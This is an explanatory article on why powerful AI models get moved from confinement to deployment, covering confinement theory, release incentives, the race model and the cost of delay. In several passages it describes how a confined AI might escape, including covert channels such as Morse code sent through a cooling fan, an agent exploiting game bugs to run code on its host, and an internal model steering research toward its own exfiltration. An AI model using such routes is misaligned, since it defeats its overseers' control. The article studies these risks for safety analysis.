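# Pressure to deploy a powerful new AI system, and how secure it is once deployed

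## From a finished model to one in use

Deployment is when an AI developer puts a trained model to use. After building a model more capable than any before, a company can keep it in a closed test environment, use it internally, share it with a few outside organisations or offer it to the public. The choice determines who has access to the model and what the model can act on. The subject draws on economics, the AI companies' record of releases, and computer security, where the problem of confining an untrusted program dates from 1973.

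### Models, weights and systems

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are stored as numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs an enormous number of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the first phase, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A second phase, post-training, adapts the model to particular uses, for instance by rewarding the kind of answer that people prefer.

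Running the model after training is called inference. Someone sends a request, and the chips pass it through the network without changing the weights. Inference is very cheap compared with training. The American research organisation RAND, in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), cited an estimate of under half a cent for about 750 words, against a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Both prices are dated, but the gap between them explains why weights matter so much, since a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training. The thief would still need computing power and the model's architecture (the plan of its layers and connections), which RAND thought easier to steal than the weights. Know-how is harder to protect than either. It is held in source code, documents and people's heads, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, and some of it can be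 passed on in a short conversation.

A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. People use it through a system built around one or more models. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content processing. Developers can also build an agent by connecting a model to tools such as a browser, a computer interface and a memory, and having it pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. A model's permissions are the tools, accounts, data and networks it may use. The same model can be harmless or hazardous depending on its permissions. Safeguards include refusals, filters, monitoring and access checks.

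A model whose main training run is finished can still become noticeably more capable, even if its name and the servers it runs on stay the same. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer on each request.

### Four stages

*Beyond Release* (2025) cites earlier work that distinguishes release, which makes a model's components available, from deployment, which is the route by which a system affects the world. Many people use the two terms interchangeably, but the distinction is useful here because a company can deploy a model without releasing it to anyone.

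In research confinement, a small team tests the model in a closed environment and gives it no real work. Internal deployment begins when the company uses the model for its own purposes. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues define it in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Limited release extends access to selected outsiders. The NTIA, a telecommunications agency within the US Commerce Department, gives the example of a developer who shares weights only with vetted researchers. It also describes staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually so that it can spot risks at one step before taking the next. Public release takes two forms. In a hosted release, users send requests to a model that stays on servers the company controls. In the other, the company publishes the weights for anyone to download.

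| Stage | Who can use the model | What it can reach | Where the weights sit | Can the developer undo the step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research confinement | A small team of testers | A closed test environment | The developer's own or rented servers | Yes, unless something has already leaked |
| Internal deployment | Employees, and other AI systems in the company | Company code, data and computing power, within its permissions | The same servers, with more people and programs connected | Mostly, though work the model has done stays behind |
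| Limited release | Selected outside organisations | Those organisations' systems too, if they connect it | Usually the developer's servers, sometimes a partner's | Mostly, but a partner who holds a copy must cooperate |
| Public release, hosted | Anyone who signs up or pays | Whatever users connect it to, within the developer's limits | Servers of the developer or its cloud partner | Partly: access can end, but outputs remain in circulation |
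| Public release, published weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Whatever anyone connects it to | Anywhere | No |

The last row of the table differs most from the others. A release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed", in the NTIA's words, and RAND concludes that guarding particular copies has no value after publication. A company that hosts its model can still add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. In a 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said that outsiders reach its most capable models through an interface, while the weights stay under the control of OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

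Even so, a hosted model's capabilities can spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this can work even when the teacher's weights are private, and that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. The student is not a copy of the teacher, and distillation alone cannot surpass the best existing model.

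The stages need not come in order, and two versions of one model can be at different stages at the same time. Stix and colleagues describe the common industry practice of experimenting with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. The public gets a version trained further to refuse harmful requests. The internal and public versions may therefore share most of their training but behave very differently.

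Outsiders know least about internal deployment. Stix and colleagues found little evidence about it, but they cite the well-known case of GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before its public release. Such a period creates an internal-public gap, a difference in capability between the company's best model and the best one the public can use. The size of this gap is usually unknown.

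### Confinement

Confinement means restricting what an AI system can reach and whom it can communicate with. Older texts also call it "boxing" or "containment", and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three words as synonyms.

The idea comes from ordinary computing. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on a shared computer and gives it confidential data, say for a tax calculation. Access controls can stop the program from opening the customer's other files, but not from passing on the data it was given. The confinement problem is how to prevent that leak.

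Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as a file that the program's owner can collect later. Others are less obvious. The program might encode the data in the bill for its services, since the owner must receive a copy. Or it might vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that a second program running at the same time can read a message from changes in the system's speed. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel, meaning a channel not intended for communication. Such a channel is slow and noisy, but with suitable encoding the message gets through as long as the program has any effect on the system.

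All of these leaks would stop if a confined program kept no memory between runs and called no other program. Lampson judged the ban on calls "quite impractical", because even reading a file or sharing a processor involves the operating system. His alternative lets a confined program call others if they are trusted or confined themselves, and requires that the customer determine what goes into the bill and the other channels. Where enforcement would take too many resources, the customer can settle for limiting the rate of leakage. Lampson also pointed out that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program while it runs, not a built-in property. This applies directly to AI models, since the same weights can be run with confinement one day and without it the next.

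*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) applied the problem to AI, in response to the philosopher David Chalmers's discussion of how to make an advanced AI "leakproof". *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises the task as restricting an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that performs at or above human level across many domains) to an environment from which it cannot communicate without authorisation.

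This changes who the adversary is. Lampson wanted to protect the customer's data from the program's owner, while Yampolskiy wanted to protect everyone outside from the program itself. The permitted channel also becomes a problem, since a system that can converse with its operator may be able to persuade or trick that operator. Covert channels remain a problem too. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* describes a hypothetical system that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. A bare model meets Lampson's condition about memory, because it carries nothing over from one request to the next, but developers deliberately add memory to agents because an agent that forgets everything is not much use.

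*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists what a test container has to do. It must block unintended inputs and outputs, including radio interference and deleted files still on a disk. It must keep the system from altering the logs that researchers rely on, or from disabling the tripwires that halt it when it misbehaves. After a test, the team must be able to restore the hardware to a clean state. Cutting the internet connection meets only some of these requirements. Engineering also can't fully remove a circularity, since "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe."

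None of these three authors proposed confining a system permanently. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues call containment a tool for developing and testing systems that would eventually be safe without it. Strict confinement also makes a system less useful to its creators, so they have a reason to loosen the confinement.

### Theft, misuse and harmful action

A sealed test environment guards against three dangers at the same time, which makes it easy to run them together.

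Theft means copying the model's weights without permission. The thief may be a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or an employee. Misuse means using the model to do harm, such as writing malware or planning an attack, and doesn't require a break-in if the company has given the user access. Harmful action by the model itself means damage that no user or developer wanted.

Babcock and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a hypothetical system trained to get high scores in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run arbitrary code. A sufficiently capable system might find the same bugs and use them to raise its score beyond what the game normally allows, then look for flaws in the computer hosting the game that could raise it further. The system could end up running its own code on a server even though nobody told it to attack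 anything and it has no hostility towards people.

Once a model leaves the sealed environment, the risks of theft, misuse and harmful action by the model depend on different things. The risk of theft depends largely on where the weights are stored and how many people and programs can access them. The risk of misuse depends on who can send requests and which safeguards are in place. The risk of harmful action depends mainly on what the model is permitted to do. If a company lets its internal coding agent change the code base without human review, this last risk rises, but the other two may barely change because the company has added no users and moved no weights. Publishing the weights leaves nothing to steal, but it also ends the developer's ability to police how the model is used.

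One of these dangers can also lead to another. According to the NTIA, anyone who holds the weights can get around safeguards more easily, so misuse may follow a theft. An AI system could also play a part in the theft. Stix and colleagues mention the possibility that an internally deployed system steers research towards its own escape from the company's servers.

### What it means to be first

A "first" system here means one that exceeds every earlier system in some important capability. Being first depends on timing. If an identical model arrived two years later, people would already be used to what it could do.

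Nobody, including its builders, has experience with the first system of its kind. Babcock and colleagues expected the first human-level AI to be an experimental program with bugs, and thought it might emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for narrower tasks. The team would then be running it without the precautions it needed. Stix and colleagues suspect that developers discover some of what their internal systems can do simply by using them, and some security problems only after a failure. Testing helps, but it does not always establish what a system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

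Defenders have not prepared for the new model either, because the people who maintain software, run hospitals or watch for disease outbreaks plan around the tools that attackers already have. If a new model finds security flaws much faster than earlier models did, every flaw still unrepaired when it is deployed becomes easier to exploit. With a few months' access to the model before then, software maintainers might have repaired many of those flaws. How much warning defenders get, and whether they get the model before attackers do, depends on when and how the developer releases it.

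A developer's lead over its rivals lasts only until a competitor trains a comparable system or catches up through leaked weights or know-how. While it is ahead, the developer can sell access to its system and also use the system to help build the next one. Stix and colleagues think this internal use could become so profitable that some systems are never released. The developer may not be sure it is ahead, since its rivals could also be keeping their best models private.

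What pushes any such system from one stage to the next when its developer could in principle have stopped? And how does the move affect its security against theft, misuse and the model's own harmful actions?

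## The argument that a useful AI will not stay confined

On 15 June 2001, Carl Feynman posted a story about a confined AI to SL4, a mailing list on superhuman intelligence. He was replying to another member, Jimmy Wales, who had imagined visiting such an AI for half an hour with a gun but no key, and threatening to shoot its processor. Feynman granted that an AI is easy to keep in a box if nobody ever means to let it out. He worried about owners who plan to let it out one day and must decide when.

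In the story, visitors go in one at a time, and the AI does each of them a favour without ever asking to leave. The first comes out with stock tips that make him a billionaire, and the second with advice that saves her marriage. The third has a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The fourth has gained spiritual insights and starts a mass movement. The fifth has the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia.

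The owner then starts to receive requests. The billionaire offers five billion dollars if the AI can run a mutual fund. The wife wants it to counsel other couples by telephone, and the mathematician wants to write to it about further theorems. The pharmacologist asks for a brain scanner, a chemistry lab and some patients. The spiritual leader's followers plan to hold a peaceful vigil on the owner's lawn until they get personal counselling. An owner who can refuse all of these people still has to deal with a board of directors, a government, and perhaps a system administrator who has taken a backup tape.

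In Feynman's story, the owner lets the AI out, and it soon has billions of dollars, a worldwide reputation and an organised following. If it then turns out to be less nice than it seemed, nobody can do anything about it. Feynman concluded that developers should build an AI to be friendly rather than rely on confining it. He thought that a superintelligence could probably control people's minds, but he left this out of the story because some people disagreed and because the pressure to release the AI builds up even without that ability.

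The visitors want different things. The wife and the mathematician want more people to have access to the AI, or more time with it. The billionaire and the pharmacologist want it to have new permissions, such as money to invest or a laboratory to run. The administrator's tape is theft. An owner could grant some of these requests and refuse others, but Feynman treated them as a single decision to let the AI loose.

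One of the five favours has now happened. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that he got it by patiently prompting an unreleased model. Volunteers checked the proof within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described a failed attempt at a proof by an unreleased research version of Claude, which made progress on a related problem instead. Unlike in Feynman's setting, Alpöge was an employee using a model in internal deployment, and Anthropic was already selling other versions of Claude to the public.

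### Reasons for letting an AI out

Sotala and Yampolskiy made the same case in general terms in 2015. An AI that acts freely can serve its creators better than one under outside constraints, so they doubted that every developer would adopt such constraints. They thought the owners of even an "oracle", a hypothetical AI that only answers questions, would be tempted to turn it into an agent. In high-frequency trading, for example, algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, so a trader who stopped to approve each decision would lose to one who didn't. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected autonomous systems to take over wherever the stakes are high, opponents are active and speed matters.

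A year later, Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* classified the reasons people might release an AI voluntarily. The most familiar is profit, or fear of competitors. A business might run better with an AI in charge, since it could think faster than the managers, take in more information and avoid office politics. A company that held back might lose to rivals that didn't. Sotala expected this pressure to start while AI systems were still narrow and to grow as they became more general.

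Other people might object on principle to confining an AI because they believe machines could have moral rights, a possibility some philosophers have considered. Sotala added that a designer might come to see an AI as something like a child and feel that it deserved freedom, even while knowing it could not suffer.

Researchers might also release an AI, or never confine it, because they are confident that it is safe. They may believe, perhaps correctly, that it is too weak to do harm or that they have given it good values. Sotala noted that AI researchers in 2016 did not confine their systems, which was reasonable given how limited those systems were, and that many of the systems were connected directly to the internet.

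The last reason on Sotala's list is desperation, an idea he took from the economist James Miller. Someone who is dying or losing a war might free an AI that could well be dangerous. For a person who cares most about their own survival, a small chance of rescue is better than near-certain death. Sotala's later post, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, adds criminals and terrorists, who might want the AI to do damage.

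Sotala also described an AI that stays confined but ends up making the decisions. People who receive its advice may lack the time, knowledge or confidence to check it, especially once it has a record of being right. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave the example of APACHE, a program that advises doctors. As doctors come to trust it, they may act on its recommendations automatically, and a doctor who disagrees may find it increasingly hard to say so. Following the program also helps them avoid blame. In Sotala's later version, an AI officially only advises a corporation, but it has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it.

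Some military systems already leave people with little more than nominal control. Sotala cites a Human Rights Watch report on automatic missile and rocket defences, whose operators have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. An AI in that position could have a large effect on the world without an internet connection. Confinement limits which channels the AI can use, but the people who receive its output decide how much to rely on it.

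### The argument as premises

Put more formally, the argument has four premises:

1. Confinement makes an AI system less useful.
2. Somebody with influence over the decision has a reason to loosen the confinement.
3. The decision comes up again and again.
4. Loosening is hard to reverse.

If all four are true, the owners have to refuse every time, because the people who want the system released need to succeed only once. The AI's helpfulness is then enough to get it released, even if nobody is reckless and the AI doesn't plot an escape.

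### How much usefulness confinement costs

People disputed the loss of usefulness even before Feynman wrote. In an October 2000 mailing-list message quoted in Fabulich's *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* (2000), James Rogers proposed strictly limiting an AI's resources until people had prepared for emergencies. He thought a constrained AI would still be extraordinarily useful, even well below its potential.

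Feynman's story supports Rogers, because all five visitors got their favours while the AI was in the box. The argument depends on how much more the owners would get by opening the box, which varies a lot from task to task.

Mathematics is probably the field best suited to confinement. Alpöge's proof is a library of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran it through several independent checkers, some written by third parties in different programming languages. Checking the proof did not require anyone to trust Claude, and the answer was just as valuable a week later. A sealed AI could have produced the same file, and somebody could have carried it out on a disk.

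Even so, a strict guard would worry about that file because it is far too long for anyone to read, and compiling a Lean library can execute code on the user's machine. Dozens of people compiled this one within a day. Nothing suggests that it contained anything except a proof, but it was a very large channel out of the model, of the kind Lampson wanted customers to control.

Confinement would, however, remove most of the benefit of the mutual fund and the telephone counselling, because the fund's value lies in acting quickly on fresh information and the counselling's in talking to a great many people. An intermediate case is Yampolskiy's proposal to allow only "safe questions", which a human could in principle answer without help. For example, a researcher with two possible cures for cancer might ask which to pursue first. The answer would save time, but limiting the system to such questions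 rules out most of what would make a superhuman system worth having.

The premise is therefore true for many of the most profitable uses and close to false for some scientific ones. Confinement can also become easier. Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended looking into off-the-shelf confinement software for teams that would not otherwise make the effort, though they feared that a team running a basic package might think it had done enough.

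### Who wants it loosened

It is easy to find somebody with a reason to loosen confinement, but harder to show that they can get their way. Feynman's petitioners all want release, and nobody on the lawn is protesting against it. In a real company, the security staff, the lawyers and any directors who fear a disaster may oppose release.

The mathematicians of 2026 did not behave like Feynman's mathematician either. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Association for Human Mathematics complained in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human could claim to understand the proof, and said that AI corporations "urgently require democratic oversight". In September AGMAI, an advisory group on mathematics and AI, had asked companies in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) to stop testing advanced problems on models that other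 scientists could not use. It asked for this even though companies could also have answered its complaint by releasing the models.

Pressure from inside a company may matter more than pressure from the public. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that an internal model, whose training had begun only on 28 August, had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Its progress surprised the company's mathematicians. OpenAI called the promise of these capabilities substantial and wrote that it was working through their broader deployment.

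Outsiders also can't demand a system they have never heard of. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) reports that Alpöge found his proof late on a Sunday. He asked the chief executive, Dario Amodei, about his ability to announce it before announcing it the following Friday, a day after Anthropic's stock market debut. Such secrecy can hold off public demand for a while, but not demand from employees and executives, who know exactly what the system can do.

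So the premise holds in most companies if "a reason" includes sincere confidence that the system is safe. This does not imply that the people who want release will usually win.

### The same decision every month

Refusing a release seldom settles the matter. New customers ask, new test results arrive, and the money spent on training stays unrecovered. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that the owners of a confined system decide to release it. The chance that they hold out for one month is 0.95. If the months are independent, the chance that they hold out for 24 months is 0.95 multiplied by itself 24 times, or about 29%. The chance of release within two years is the remainder:

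1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 0.71, or 71%.

Small changes in the monthly figure make a large difference over time.

| Chance of release each month | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 21% | 45% |
| 5% | 46% | 71% | 95% |
| 10% | 72% | 92% | Over 99% |

To keep the two-year chance below 10%, the owners would have to keep the monthly chance below about 0.44%. Nobody has measured the real figure for any company, so the table is an illustration of how the risk accumulates, not a forecast.

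The calculation also depends heavily on the monthly decisions being independent. A board that refused in January for good reasons will probably refuse in February if those reasons still stand. If half of all companies are strict and never release, and the other half are lax and release with a 10% chance each month, an observer who can't tell them apart would still put the chance of release in the first month at 5%. But the chance within two years is now 46%, half of the 92% chance for a lax company. After 24 refusals, the observer should be about 93% sure that the company is strict, and should put the chance of release the following month at under 1%.

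Dependence between months can also make the monthly chance rise over time, since each month of delay may add to the losses, wear down the people who object or bring a rival's product closer to market. A calculation based on the first month's 5% would then be too low. A company can also change how often the question comes up, for instance by agreeing to reopen it only when specified new evidence arrives.

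Even where the simple formula is right, confinement may last long enough to be useful. With a steady 5% chance of release each month, the average wait is 20 months. By then the system may no longer be the first of its kind, and defenders may have had time to repair many of the flaws it could exploit. The owners may also release it because their tests went well, and the 71% figure does not distinguish that decision from giving in to pressure.

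### Many people who could each act alone

The risk grows with the number of people involved as well as with time. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

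Even if all the scientists want what is best for the world, each can only estimate whether publication would do more good than harm, and some estimates are too optimistic. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and the larger the group is, the further off that person's estimate is likely to be. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

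Suppose ten people could each release an AI, and releasing it would be harmful. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking release beneficial, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If release instead requires at least six of the ten to agree, the chance of a harmful release falls to about 1 in 7,000.

As with the months, the figure changes if the mistakes are not independent. Ten employees who read the same flawed test report may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case where they always agree, ten people are no more likely to release the system than one person is, so the chance is 10% under either rule and requiring six signatures doesn't help.

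Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to conformity. They can pool their evidence before anyone acts, or defer to the group's judgement. Someone who finds that nobody else favours an action can also treat this as evidence that they have misjudged it. If instead any one of ten people can veto a release, a single excessive pessimist can block a beneficial one.

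The unilateralist's curse applies only partly to a confined AI. An official release usually needs approval from several people, so one optimistic engineer cannot order it, but one person may be able to copy the weights. And if several companies have built comparable systems, each can release its own without asking the others, so the most optimistic company determines when the first one is released. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg get this result for people who care only about the common good, and the prospect of private profit makes the problem worse.

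### Whether the owners can go back

Owners can technically undo most steps short of publishing the weights, but Feynman's AI is hard to recapture because of the money and followers it has gained outside. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly argue that an AI people have come to rely on may be impossible to reset or modify, even while it is still confined. The billionaire's investors and the pharmacologist's patients would object loudly to losing it, and their arguments would be stronger than before because they could point to what they would lose.

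The repeated-decision calculation assumes that release is permanent, and its result changes a lot if owners can reverse the release. Suppose that each month the owners of a confined system have a 5% chance of loosening it, and the owners of a loosened system have a 20% chance of tightening it again. In the long run the system is loose for 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, of the time. If dependence on the system cuts the chance of tightening to 1%, the share rises to 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%. Being able to reverse a release helps a lot, but only if the owners are still willing to do it after customers have built their work around the system. Harm done while the system is loose may also be permanent.

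### Objections

Sotala argues that the risk of ruin may not stop every company from handing power to an AI system. He accepts that the cost of malfunction will hold back large, established firms, but he thinks it could also encourage startups to take the risk in order to overtake those firms. His main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 through a software fault. Financial companies kept using trading algorithms because the profits were worth it.

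Knight's loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was large but limited and fell mainly on the firm and its investors, who had chosen to take the risk. Firms can weigh a danger like that against the expected profit and go ahead, but they may be more careful with one that threatens their existence. Fear of loss is least likely to restrain a company when most of the damage would fall on outsiders, as it could with a dangerous AI.

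Another reply is that societies have held back technologies before. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss the writer Bill McKibben's examples, which include China giving up seafaring in the 1400s, Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries abandoning the pesticide DDT and the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer. They find these examples unconvincing because China now has a navy, Japan fought in the Second World War, and DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, which advanced AI probably does not. They find no case of a society permanently giving up a multi-purpose technology, although they accept that international regulation of many technologies has succeeded.

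But requiring a restraint to last "for good" is a demanding standard. Developers can confine a particular AI system without giving up AI, and the confinement only has to last until they know whether the system is safe or until others are ready for it. A restraint that eventually ended could therefore still count as a success. AI companies have also delayed or cancelled their own releases, which is closer evidence than examples from the age of sail.

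Finally, strict confinement might work if everybody practised it. No company would lose business to a less careful rival, and nobody could undo a cautious team's work by releasing a similar system. Sotala and Yampolskiy report broad agreement that outside constraints could give people more time when used on less advanced systems but would be useless against a truly superintelligent one, so even universal confinement would probably be temporary. It would also need international cooperation, and a single country that refused could undo it.

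How hard that would be depends on how many developers have to agree. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which outsiders might detect without elaborate surveillance. When only a few companies can afford to train a leading system, a small agreement could cover all of them. The agreement would have to add members as more companies caught up, and each new member could decide to leave.

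## Competition and the cost of waiting

Agreements to hold back AI systems are fragile because each company gains by releasing while the others wait. When a model is finished, its developer has already paid to train it. The developer earns nothing from customers until it sells access, and the model's lead over rivals shrinks in the meantime.

### Costs already paid and revenue not yet earned

The money spent training a model is a sunk cost, meaning it is gone whether or not the company releases the model, so in principle it should not affect that decision. A model that cost $1 billion to train is no more worth releasing than an identical one that cost $10 million. But the company can earn a return on that spending only by using or selling the model, and delay saves it little because it has usually committed to its chips and data centres years ahead. A carmaker that postpones a new car, by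 contrast, saves on steel and wages. The AI company can recover part of the loss by using the idle chips for research or to serve older models.

Anthropic published detailed financial figures on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts revenue for the third quarter alone at $16.8 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month. If Anthropic delayed a new model, it would lose only part of this revenue, because customers would keep paying for the old ones. If a two-month delay reduced revenue by 18% for those months, the company would lose about $2 billion.

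The third quarter also gives a rough idea of what it costs to fall behind. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% over three months, which Mowshowitz calls disappointing. The same figures imply that in the previous quarter it had grown to about two and a half times its starting level. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to competition, because users disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, but he also mentions a seasonal dip and problems with data retention. Anthropic was still growing very fast despite having fallen behind on quality.

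Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on further growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) puts its committed infrastructure spending at $900.9 billion, more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. It could easily survive a $2 billion delay, but it could not meet its commitments if growth stopped.

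What a company loses by delaying depends on which stage it delays. If it postpones public release, it loses sales, but its employees can still use the model to build the next one. If it postpones internal deployment, it loses that help as well. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to automate AI research and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Under that plan, competitive pressure is strongest for internal deployment, which customers never see.

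### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a mathematical model to work out how much safety competing teams would give up. In it, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

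The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and a team values its own success at *e* more than a rival's. The cut therefore gains the team *se*ε/µ. The team also had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so the cut costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

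*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at total safety if µ is at least *en*. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With µ = 1, two fully hostile teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five such teams settle on 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so each has less reason to worry about the risk it would run if it won, while the advantage it gets from cutting safety stays the same.

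Information changes the result too. The table gives the chance of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with µ = 1 throughout.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

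The teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is, since it has little chance of winning otherwise. When every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins. If it leads the second-strongest team by Δ, it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would give it less than a 20% chance of a success worth 1. Letting the leader win would give it a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is at least as good. The leader can therefore keep its safety at 0.4 without losing first place. If its lead were half as large, it could keep its safety at only 0.2.

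More competitors can lower the chance of disaster instead of raising it if each team knows only its own capability, and if skill matters much more than risk-taking. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, which also reduces the number of teams. They note that keeping capabilities secret can make the race safer but also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

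### What the race model leaves out

These results depend heavily on there being only one prize. AI companies that come second still have customers, as Anthropic's third quarter showed, so commercial enmity is probably well below 1. With µ = 1 and five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, the risk disappears once enmity falls to 0.2. But real companies know a good deal about one another from published test results. If the five teams knew every team's capability exactly, the risk at that level of enmity would still be about 39%.

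Enmity does not require dislike. A startup behaves as if *e* = 1 if being overtaken by a rival would bankrupt it and it could lose no more than that in a disaster. A large company with other businesses can survive coming second. This supports Sotala's suspicion that startups would take risks that established firms avoid.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that precautions only slow a team down. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, one commenter objected that developers will have to make their systems safe in at least some respects if the systems are to work in the real world. This is true of many precautions. A coding agent that deletes its customers' files will not sell, so competition gives companies no reason to drop the precautions that prevent this. But it does push them to drop precautions that protect outsiders or guard against accidents too rare for customers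 to notice.

The same commenter proposed adding a government regulator, which the model lacks. Armstrong and colleagues mention other refinements, such as uncertain information and levels of enmity that vary between teams. They also wrote about building the first AI rather than releasing it. The model can be applied to release if *s* stands for how much of its planned testing a company finishes before release, though a company can still withdraw a hosted model if problems appear. The exact percentages are not forecasts for any real company. The more useful result is that teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still choose a high risk of one.

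### An example of the cost of delay

A company can also have a reason to release too early when it has no rivals at all, if most of the damage from an accident would fall on other people. Suppose that waiting two months to run more tests would cost a firm $2 billion. The tests would cut the chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage by one percentage point. Waiting then saves society

0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion

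in expectation, which is five times what it costs the firm. But suppose the firm would bear only 5% of the damage, or $50 billion. Its own expected saving is

0.01 × $50 billion = $0.5 billion.

Since this is less than $2 billion, a firm that considers only its own money will release the model, even if it knows the risk exactly.

With these figures, society gains from the delay if the tests cut the chance of an accident by more than 0.2 percentage points, but the firm gains only if they cut it by more than 4 points. For any reduction between the two, the firm releases the model even though society would be better off if it waited. The firm would wait for the one-point reduction if it had to bear at least 20% of the damage.

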